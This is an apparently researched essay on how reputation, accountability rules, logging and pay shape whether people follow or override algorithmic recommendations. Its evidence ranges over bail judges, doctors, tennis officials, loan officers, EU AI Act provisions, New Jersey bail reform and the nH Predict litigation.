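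If the hospital also sees the diagnoses, it can tell when a doctor has missed the disease. Only bad doctors miss it, so one miss proves that a doctor is bad. Diagnosing the disease in a healthy patient doesn't reveal whether she is good or bad, because both kinds of doctor make that mistake equally often. So a doctor who cares about her reputation has a reason to diagnose the disease in everyone. If all doctors do this, they are right only half the time, and the hospital can't tell the good ones from the bad ones.

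The damage occurs because one answer is much better for a doctor's reputation than the other. If good doctors could also recognise at least three-quarters of healthy patients, doctors would still diagnose honestly even if the hospital could see their diagnoses. In that case the hospital should look at them, because they would help it identify the good doctors without changing how anyone behaves.

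Prat's model contains no algorithm, but it can be applied by analogy to a log of overrides, which is a record of actions. Showing the log to managers is likely to do the most harm where overriding or following the algorithm makes someone look much more able, regardless of how the decision turns out.

Prat also finds that employers can look at experts' actions more safely when they are more likely to see the consequences, because an expert who imitates an able colleague then risks being visibly wrong. A company that traces every forecast to its result can therefore look at overrides more safely than a court that never learns what a detained defendant would have done. An employer could also hold back override records until the outcomes are in, much as Swedish law gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. This wouldn't solve the problem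 in Weitzner's model, though, where the manager already knows the outcomes and workers still override to impress him.

An employer's promise not to look at experts' actions matters most when those actions reveal a lot about ability, because experts are then most tempted to distort them. The promise is also hardest to keep in those cases, because the employer would learn the most by looking once the experts had acted honestly.

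### A floor on the average test score

A firm can also leave everything visible and limit how far a manager may depart from the algorithm. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) analyses how a firm should do this when a hiring manager has useful private information but is also biased. The firm and the manager both see each applicant's test score. Only the manager knows how the interview went and how much she likes the applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. The firm can't tell whether she favours an applicant because of the interview or because of bias, and it doesn't pay her for results. It can only restrict which sets of applicants she may hire.

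In Frankel's main case, the best restriction on a hiring manager is to require a minimum average test score among the people she hires and otherwise let her choose freely. Suppose the minimum is 70 and she has four jobs to fill. If an excellent reference makes her want an applicant who scored 46, the other three must average at least 78. She then has to pass over some applicants with middling scores whom she might have preferred, so she will hire the low scorer only if she feels strongly about him.

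The firm should discount her enthusiasm, but not ignore it. Let *U* be how much she values an applicant, including her bias, and *T* the test score. If quality, scores, impressions and biases all follow normal distributions, the applicant's expected quality is

β_T × *T* + β_U × *U*, where β_U = η / (η + σ_B²).

Here η measures how much her honest opinion of quality varies among applicants with the same score, and σ_B² measures how much her bias varies. If the two are equal, an applicant she likes one unit more is on average half a unit better for the firm.

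In a numerical example from Frankel, β_U is 0.26 and the firm hires a third of its applicants. The table applies the formulas to a test on which applicants average 52 points, with a standard deviation of 20. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Who chooses | Average test score of hires | Average quality of hires |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, freely | 60 | 0.49 |
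| Test alone | 74 | 0.49 |
| Manager, with a floor of 70 | 70 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased manager with the same information, freely | 65 | 0.81 |

Full discretion and no discretion are equally good here, and the floor is about a fifth better than either. The best floor would rise to 72 if the manager's biases were twice as strong, and it would fall if she were better at judging applicants.

The firm may not know how biased or well informed a manager is. One who wants to hire many low scorers could be an excellent judge of people or very biased. Under some further assumptions, a floor is still the best rule, set at the level that is right on average for the managers it constrains. Managers with weak biases and little private information will choose to stay above it. The firm will then want to make them follow the test even more closely, because the low scorers they narrowly accepted are worse than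 the high scorers they narrowly rejected. But it must not intervene, because managers who expected it to would choose differently in the first place.

Frankel's manager is biased towards particular applicants, whereas a manager who wants to look independent gains from the override itself. A floor limits both, but the manager who wants to look independent may still use her freedom on hires that look bold instead of those she has good evidence for. A floor doesn't change what a manager does if she follows the test to avoid blame, because her average of 74 already satisfies it. Requiring an average of exactly 70 might help her more, because it would make her use her judgement on some hires. It would presumably also give her an excuse if one of them went badly, since the firm had told her to depart from the test. In Frankel's main case, an exact average works as well as a floor.

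The firm could do better still by hiding the test scores from the manager and asking her to rate every applicant. It would check whether her ratings were as spread out, and as closely related to the scores, as honest ratings would be. If they weren't, it would fill the jobs at random. She can't inflate her favourites' ratings without failing this check, so she rates everyone honestly and the firm reaches the 0.81 in the bottom row. However, this only works if there are many applicants and the firm already knows how good her judgement is.

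### Paying people after a failure

According to *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, the cheapest way to correct an adviser who is too cautious is to pay her when a risky recommendation fails. In the paper's numerical example, a risky project gains the organisation 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, so the adviser should recommend it if the chance of success is at least 50 per cent. But because only risky advice tests her ability, she recommends it only if the chance is at least about 52.5 per cent.

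A bonus for success would also make her bolder, but most of it would go to projects she would have recommended anyway. Suppose the organisation wants her to recommend any project with at least a 50.8 per cent chance of success. Projects above that line succeed 62.9 per cent of the time on average. To make a project at the line worth one more unit to her, a success bonus has to be 1 / 0.508 = 1.97. The organisation pays it on 62.9 per cent of her risky recommendations, so it costs an average of 1.24 per recommendation. A payment after failure has to be 1 / 0.492 = 2.03, but the organisation pays it only 37.1 per cent of the time, so it costs an average of 0.75, or 39 per cent less.

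Removing all of her caution is never worthwhile. A project with a 50 per cent chance of success is only just worth doing, so the organisation loses almost nothing if she leaves it out, and saves on the payments. The best threshold in the example is 50.8 per cent.

Instead of cash, the protection could be a guarantee that the adviser will keep her job, or a rule that her superiors judge each decision by whether it was defensible at the time. If company policy limits such protection, the organisation should use as much as it can before adding a bonus for success. Confidential review can also help, because when a reviewer quietly stops some bad projects, outsiders can't tell those recommendations from safe ones, and the adviser has less to fear. In the example, she needs no further encouragement once the reviewer catches about 5 per cent of bad projects.

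This model concerns human advice, so applying it to algorithms is an inference. The case is strongest when the algorithm recommends the cautious option. If a loan officer approves a loan against its advice and the borrower defaults, she may be blamed for both the default and ignoring a warning. Her bank could promise not to count a default against her if she recorded a sensible reason beforehand. A court wouldn't pay a judge each time a released defendant committed a crime, but it could agree to assess the release on what she knew at the time.

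The result also depends on the adviser not knowing her own ability. In Chen (2015), which the paper cites, advisers who do know theirs may take too many risks rather than too few. Weitzner's workers know their own skill and already override too much, so protecting them from failure would make showing off less risky.

For workers like these, Weitzner considers a long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance. A worker with nothing to gain from her reputation would be willing to use the algorithm efficiently, and some shares in the company could give her a reason to. But a skilled worker could leave for a better offer, and the job would appeal most to people who expected to perform badly.

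### Giving discretion to people who use it well

About 10 per cent of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than the algorithm. Institutions could leave discretion with people like them and take it away from the rest, but identifying them is difficult. In a yes-or-no task, overrides that are right half the time add nothing, because the algorithm's recommendations would have been right just as often. If 60 per cent of a person's overrides are right, every 100 overrides produce 20 more correct decisions than following the algorithm would have.

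Suppose an employer wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising the second person and accepts a 5 per cent chance of being fooled by the first. The number of overrides it needs to check is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. To recognise someone who is right 55 per cent of the time, it would need about 620.

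These must be overrides with known outcomes, which can take years to collect. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study each released, on average, about 53 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. At that rate, collecting 150 would take more than a decade. Decisions to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing would never count, because no one can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

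The employer would also make mistakes when testing many people at once. Suppose six of 62 decision-makers are right in 60 per cent of their overrides and the other 56 in 50 per cent. With about 150 overrides each, the test should pick out about five of the six good ones, but also about three of the others by luck.

An employer needs less data if people record their own answer before they see the recommendation, because every disagreement then provides evidence, including those in which they went on to follow the algorithm. It can also grant discretion by type of case instead of by person, which lets it pool overrides from different people. Ten buyers at a car-parts retailer, for example, would need only 15 overrides each to provide 150 for new products. That retailer's buyers were much better at overriding on new products than on old ones.

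People may change their behaviour once they know that their record matters. If an employer judges workers by the percentage of their overrides that are right, it is safest for them to override only when almost certain. A worker who makes 30 overrides and gets 24 right has a rate of 80 per cent, but she has improved results by only 18 decisions. A colleague who makes 100 and gets 60 right has a rate of 60 per cent, but has improved results by 20 decisions. Subtracting wrong overrides from right ones would treat the two more fairly. Frankel raises a similar problem with using a manager's past hires to set her future discretion, and suggests basing the rules on the pooled results of many managers instead.

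### Choosing which cases reach a human

An organisation could also decide some cases automatically and send only the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for choosing which cases to send. They tested it by asking online participants to judge whether statements were true or false.

The method needs one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing that the AI's probability of "true" is *x*. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, its own classification is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The organisation should automate a case when that probability is higher than *V*(*x*). For example, if the AI gives one answer a 95 per cent probability and people who see this are right 88 per cent of the time, the organisation should automate the case. If the AI's probability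 is 60 per cent and people are right 70 per cent of the time, a person should decide.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in one experiment and used it to predict how accurate five different arrangements would be in a second. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the uncertain ones with the AI's full prediction available to them. When people decided every case, always showing them the prediction worked best, though a simple signal of "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" worked about as well.

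People often departed from confident predictions they should have followed. Almost all of this came from overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. Automating cases where the AI is confident prevents these mistakes whatever their cause, because workers who never see a case can't override the prediction to look clever or follow it to stay out of trouble.

Where the AI's prediction was uncertain, showing it to people added almost nothing to their accuracy. An employer worried about strategic behaviour could therefore automate the confident cases and send people the rest without a prediction. Those people would have no recommendation to override or follow for reputation's sake, and the firm would lose very little accuracy. Withholding uncertain recommendations rests on the same reasoning and, as McLaughlin and Spiess put it, forces an active decision.

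However, the curve may look different when people are being watched. An employer who estimated it with anonymous volunteers could automate too few cases, since nervous or ambitious staff may use the same prediction less well than the volunteers did. The employer also has to know how often the AI is right, which is difficult in lending or bail because of the selective labels problem. In some settings, the public may insist that a person make the final decision.

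The best division of cases between people and AI also changes as AI improves. The participants worked with predictions from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent some cases to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o. Its estimated accuracy was only negligibly better than letting the AI decide every case. For tasks like this one, whether people need to be involved may soon matter more than how to stop them from overriding strategically.

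### When one remedy undoes another

People who make the final decision may face both pressures. For the doctor in the earlier example, whose AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the extra blame for failed overrides and the reputational penalty for visible switches cancel out, so she overrides at the correct threshold of 80 per cent confidence.

| What the hospital changes | Confidence she needs to override |
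|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Stops colleagues from seeing how often she switches | 87% |
| Removes the extra blame for failed overrides | 70% |
| Both | 80% |

Either reform alone makes her decisions worse. If her confidence in disagreements is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent, hiding her switches leads to about one more wrong decision in every 230 disagreements, and removing the extra blame leads to about one more in every 100.

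Hiding the recommendation from everyone, including courts and patients, would remove both pressures, but it would also take away protection that some people need. For example, a judge who can no longer cite a recommendation to release will probably detain more people.

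## Tests of remedies and the rules now in force

Many organisations leave the final decision with a person but ask for an explanation of any override. The best test of this requirement is a trial in antibiotic prescribing, in which doctors had to justify departing from clinical guidelines. Those guidelines are fixed rules, so the trial doesn't show how people respond when the advice is a prediction a model has learned to make about one patient.

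Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, ran an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They looked at visits for illnesses such as colds, bronchitis and flu, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. Each practice received one or more of three interventions, or none:

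- **Justification:** when a clinician ordered an antibiotic, the software asked her to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, the record said that she had given no justification.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the software listed other treatments she could offer.
- **Peer comparison:** regular emails told her whether she was among the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing.

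| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The result for suggested alternatives could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. The controls' rate also fell by 11 points, perhaps because they knew that researchers were following their prescribing. A clinic that compared only its own rates before and after introducing the prompt would have credited the prompt with an 18-point fall, more than twice its real effect.

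The prompt may have worked because typing a reason takes effort, or because colleagues who open the record later can read it. A prompt that deleted the reason immediately would have required the same effort, but colleagues couldn't have read the reason. If prescribing had fallen less with that version, the difference would have come from prescribers' concern for their reputation.

The effect faded once the prompts stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that, over the next 12 months, prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent among clinicians who had been asked for justifications, and from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent among those who had received peer comparisons. The controls' rate fell from about 14 to 12 per cent. The justification group lost about three-quarters of its advantage over the controls, and the peer-comparison group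 a little over a third. After a year, only the peer-comparison group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

The researchers suggest that the effect of peer comparison lasted because clinicians had made careful prescribing part of their "professional self-image", as Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) puts it, whereas the effect of the justification rule depended on the prompts. If they are right, the comparisons changed what clinicians wanted, while the prompts only made prescribing more burdensome.

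The effect of feedback can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had received a teaching session and comparisons with peers. Prescribing fell from 35.2 to 23.0 per cent during the programme, then rose to 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, which reversed about half of the improvement. In *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children's medicine, programmes with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools did.

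### A cost on every override

Meeker and colleagues could treat every avoided prescription as a success, because antibiotics don't help against a cold. But when an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, some overrides are good decisions. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides adds as much work to a correct override as to a wrong one, because the decision-maker has to write the note before anyone knows whether she is right.

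Suppose writing the note bothers her as much as a five-point loss of accuracy. Under the threshold rule, she then needs five more points of confidence to override. The table again assumes that when she disagrees with the algorithm, her confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent, and that it is justified.

| Pressure she already feels | Confidence she needs, before and after the rule | Effect on her decisions |
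|---|---|---|
| None | 80% → 85% | One more error in every 400 disagreements |
| Wants to look independent | 70% → 75% | One fewer error in about 130 |
| Fears blame for a failed override | 90% → 95% | One more error in every 80 |

The usual defence of these rules is that a small burden screens out weak overrides, and the first two rows partly support it. The rule does little harm to people under no pressure, because the overrides they give up were only slightly better than the recommendation. It does more good when people were overriding to impress others. But people who already feared blame give up overrides that were much better than the recommendation. An employer therefore needs some idea of which pressure its staff are under before it adds the form.

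The screen also selects for people who are confident, whether or not they are right. Overconfident people, like many participants in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiments, would fill in the form and override the algorithm anyway.

The case for requiring written reasons is stronger if a good reason is easier to write than a bad one. A doctor who has seen a worrying X-ray can say so briefly, while a colleague with only a hunch has to invent a reason. This works only if somebody reads the reasons and rejects the empty ones. Kentucky's judges, for example, could satisfy their rule by saying "flight risk". Some sound judgements are also hard to justify in writing. An experienced nurse may be right that a patient looks ill without being able to say how she knows.

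To find out whether a rule screens well, an organisation has to count how often people follow correct advice, follow wrong advice, override correct advice and override wrong advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories to separate how often people follow an AI from how good their decisions are. Suppose staff make 20 overrides, of which 12 correct the algorithm's mistakes and 8 introduce new ones, for a net gain of 4. If a form halves both numbers, the gain falls to 2, but a manager who sees only that overrides have halved may think the form is working.

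In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received an AI's overall advice, in some cases with explanations, with separate advice from each type of data, or with both. They followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of cases with the overall advice alone, and in 66.9 per cent with both additions. The improvement came from following the AI more often, which helped because it was usually right. Participants didn't become better at telling good advice from bad.

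One way to remove the extra work of overriding is to require a reason for agreement too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with checks on a sample of agreements to catch people who approve everything. If staff override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, requiring a reason every time means they write 1,000 explanations instead of 100. Sampling reduces the writing, but it must cover overrides and agreements at the same rate to make the work equal. If staff must explain every override but only a tenth of agreements, overriding still takes far more work on average than following. If they must explain a random tenth of all decisions, and learn which ones only after deciding, overriding and following take the same work on average.

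### Judged on the method or on the result

Requiring a written reason makes people answer for how they decided, which psychologists call process accountability. Under outcome accountability, people answer for how the decision turned out. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, compared the two in a task where participants predicted results from several imperfect clues. Participants stuck too closely to the rules under process accountability and strayed too far from them under outcome accountability.

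In an uncertain task even the best rule is often wrong, so someone who has to answer for every mistake is tempted to try to beat it. Suppose a rule gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no cases right. A person who always follows it will do equally well, but if she departs from it in 30 per cent of cases without knowing which ones it has got wrong, she will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

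In two further studies, Patil and colleagues found that group norms changed these effects. Norms focused on the self reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. So the same accountability requirement could have different effects in two departments of one hospital if their norms differ.

Accountability for results looks more promising in experiments with automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave participants a simulated flight task and a computer aid that sometimes failed. Participants could miss a problem because the aid hadn't flagged it, or follow a wrong instruction although other instruments contradicted it. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such mistakes.

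The result didn't carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airline-style "glass-cockpit" aircraft and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible for the aircraft that an experimenter can't add much to that feeling.

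Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. With so few students, the result is only suggestive.

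Across three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where people can weigh each fact separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one fact depends on the others. This is a problem for justification requirements, because the cases in which a person can add something to an algorithm are often the complicated ones. A later experiment, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), had a still less favourable result.

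Time may explain some of the disagreement. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability had long-term benefits. Forecasters could see how events turned out and learn from them, which participants in a one-hour experiment have little chance to do. Bail judges have years, but they never find out what the people they detained would have done if released.

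Newer studies have added AI advice but mostly vary the money at stake rather than whether someone is observing. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people used an AI's advice more appropriately when the stakes were higher and were better at discounting it when it was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a smaller benefit from higher stakes. In one of its experiments, AI advice reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing depended on the answers and by 11 points when something did. The advice also made people about 30 points less likely to withhold judgement, and stakes didn't reduce that effect. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that directly varies accountability for an AI's errors, began in October 2025 and should finish in December 2027.

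The audience for an explanation may matter as much as its subject. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on several of these studies, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and aren't under pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Otherwise, they may adopt the audience's opinion.

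Override forms rarely meet these conditions. A hospital that has bought an algorithm and asks for reasons only when doctors depart from it shows fairly clearly that it wants the algorithm followed. Tetlock's account predicts that doctors will conform. The hospital could hide its preference better by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases and giving those reasons to a reviewer who doesn't know what the algorithm recommended.

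### Umpires and public correction

Professional tennis has unusually good data on what happens when an algorithm corrects people in public. In March 2006, the men's tour began letting players challenge line calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. A large screen then shows the result to the umpires, the players and the crowd. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the original call was right.

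*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared men's singles tennis matches from before and after players could use Hawk-Eye to challenge officials' calls (109 before, 589 after). Officials never see Hawk-Eye's answer before they make a call, so they have no recommendation to override. But Hawk-Eye was already recording at some tournaments before challenges were allowed, and it recorded every ball, whatever the official called. The researchers could therefore measure mistakes the same way before and after, with no missing outcomes, which avoids two problems that affect studies of judges.

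Officials became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

A likely reason is that some corrections are more unpleasant than others. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is over and the winner is clear. But a mistaken "out" call stops play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too.

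Challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls on balls within 100 mm of the line and 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. Officials nevertheless shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, so they were not simply avoiding the mistakes most likely to be exposed. If they were protecting themselves, they must have cared more about how bad a correction would be than about how likely it was.

The officials also adjusted their calls during matches. After a reversal of an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls in, and after a reversal of an "in" call, they called fewer in. The first response was 8.9 points larger for each reversal. Reversals had more effect than challenges that upheld the call, so officials weren't reacting only to being checked. But players choose when to challenge, and their choices may reflect how well the officials are calling that day.

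Officials may also have learned from the corrections. Before challenges began, they judged only about 43 per cent of balls landing within 20 mm of the line to be in, consistent with other evidence that people tend to misjudge fast-moving objects. Hawk-Eye could have taught them to correct this habit, and the figure was 49 per cent after challenges began. But learning should have reduced their mistakes, and the error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points. Almog and colleagues say their data can't separate learning from embarrassment or a wish to avoid disputes.

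The comparison between periods has weaknesses too. Only seven tournaments in the data took place without challenges, and they were not chosen at random. When the researchers compared only events that appear in both periods, the shift was about a third smaller and could have been due to chance.

Knowing that the machine would catch their errors didn't make officials careless. The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between matches.

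| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With challenges, before correction | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With challenges, after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the same calls, corrections alone would have left 10.20 mistakes. The change in their behaviour therefore helped if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But it would have made the system less valuable if an uncorrected "in" mistake did more than about four times as much damage as an "out" mistake.

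An institution that plans to publicise its staff's errors should therefore consider which kind of error staff would find more painful to have exposed. In tennis, the screen shows both kinds, but a court that published every rearrest after a release would expose only mistaken releases, not unnecessary detentions.

### Feedback and pay

Feedback can also change which results people notice. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara who received price recommendations for clearance sales. The tool was designed to maximise revenue, but managers paid more attention to how much stock was left and how fast it was selling. They followed the recommendations more often when the tool predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. Two interventions that drew their attention to revenue increased the use of the recommendations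 and total revenue.

Nothing suggests that these managers wanted to look clever, so they seem to have been pursuing the wrong goal. But concern for reputation can also lead a manager to pursue the wrong goal. If her boss sees unsold coats in the shop, clearing them makes her look competent even when it loses money. Feedback about revenue would then work better if her boss received it too.

Paying people for results is more direct, but it can make them avoid awkward information. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) gives some of the details. Each of the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants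 could first look at an explanation of the ratings. They could then fund only the borrower the AI preferred, or override it and approve both loans.

Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it had marked borrowers down for being non-white or female. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They seem to have preferred not to know that following a profitable recommendation might be unfair. They weren't just saving time, because they avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details.

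An audit trail of these decisions would show people following accurate predictions, with no sign of any doubts. An employer could record whether each person opened the explanation, or show the explanation to everyone. People may avoid an explanation just to protect their own conscience, though, so avoiding it isn't necessarily strategic.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) studies a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers add more to profits when they collect and use "soft" information, such as impressions that don't appear in the accounts, and less when they are tired, averse to algorithms or serving their own interests. Evaluating them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the damage from self-interest, but it worsened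 the effects of tiredness and algorithm aversion. Tying an officer's pay to results doesn't make her trust an algorithm she dislikes, and she may even try harder to beat it.

### The EU's rules on logs and oversight

The laws and company policies that govern these decisions rely heavily on records. A record's effect on behaviour depends on who sees it, whether it covers decisions to follow the algorithm as well as overrides, and whether anyone adds the outcome to it.

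The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the broadest rules. They cover "high-risk" systems, including many that help select job applicants, score borrowers or assess offenders. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

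Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. It specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include who checked the result. For a hiring or credit tool, the log must record events useful for spotting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to include the person's final decision. A provider could build a log that stores every credit score but not what the loan officer decided, so the log wouldn't show whether the officer followed or overrode the score.

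Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles address excessive deference but contain no comparable provision for people who override the output to look independent.

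Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask to see them. The Act doesn't require anyone to add outcomes to the logs, and many outcomes take longer than six months to appear. A borrower may default after two years, when the bank may already have deleted the record of what the algorithm recommended. A bank that wants to learn whether its officers' overrides were good decisions will have to keep the logs for longer, as far as data-protection law allows.

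The Act has no general rule that people must explain their overrides. The closest provision is Article 86, which mostly affects decisions that follow the AI's recommendation. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it, if the decision was based on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a low score may have to explain herself, while one who ignores the score and hires him probably won't. This could make staff slightly more willing to override in the applicant's favour.

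### Written reasons in New Jersey

New Jersey largely replaced money bail in January 2017 with a system based on risk assessment. Judges see a defendant's risk scores and a recommendation about release. Under the state's Criminal Justice Reform Act, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the document that authorises the release. A judge can usually detain a defendant only after the prosecutor has asked for detention, and must give written findings and reasons whatever the recommendation was.

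| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Must she write reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended conditions | No |
| Release | Detain | Yes |
| Against release | Detain | Yes |
| Against release | Release | Yes |

The rule therefore makes overriding more work only when the recommendation is to release. When the recommendation is against release, the judge has to write something either way, so the paperwork gives her no reason to follow it. Where judges fear a bad release more than a needless detention, this is a better design than requiring reasons only for overrides, which would further discourage them from releasing someone against the recommendation.

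The defendant and the lawyers on both sides can read the reasons, as can a higher court if someone appeals. This audience is more demanding than the pretrial officer who heard a Kentucky judge's reason over the phone. It also comes closer to Tetlock's conditions because its members have different views, with the prosecutor and the defence wanting opposite things.

The Act doesn't require anyone to attach the defendant's later behaviour to the judge's explanation. We also don't know how much having to write an explanation changes judges' decisions. New Jersey introduced risk scores, recommendations and written reasons at the same time as it nearly abolished money bail, so comparing decisions before and after 2017 can't isolate the effect of any one change.

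### Targets for following nH Predict

Some organisations may go further and punish staff for departing from an algorithm's recommendations. The best-known allegation concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The company behind it, naviHealth, belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth, which covers many older Americans through private Medicare plans.

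In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted, narrowing an earlier target of 3 per cent. The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions, even when patients needed more care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

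If these claims are true, this is a very clear case of strategic deference. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week would have reason to keep it to herself, because her supervisor was measuring her against the prediction. The record would cover both agreements and overrides, but it would count every agreement as a success and every large departure from the prediction as a failure, regardless of whether the patient recovered at home.

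Suppose the one per cent limit applies to a case manager's average, and she has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each. One per cent of 2,000 days is 20 days, so she could give four patients five extra days each without shortening anyone else's stay. Like Frankel's floor on test scores, a limit on the average leaves her some discretion for the cases she feels most strongly about. But a limit this tight makes sense only if case managers know almost nothing useful that the algorithm doesn't.

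Appeals provide the only outcomes that outsiders can easily see. According to the complaint, patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals against denials, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. That success rate doesn't show how often denials in general were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer also can't assume that a denial was right because nobody appealed, since many of these patients were old, ill and unsure how to appeal.

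Medicare's rules give clinicians formal authority. Since January 2024, private Medicare plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a doctor or another qualified professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the Medicare agency said in guidance that plans may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. These rules govern decisions about patients, so a plan could satisfy them and still rate its case managers by how closely they matched the algorithm, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines authority to include that overriding the algorithm must not harm a person's career.
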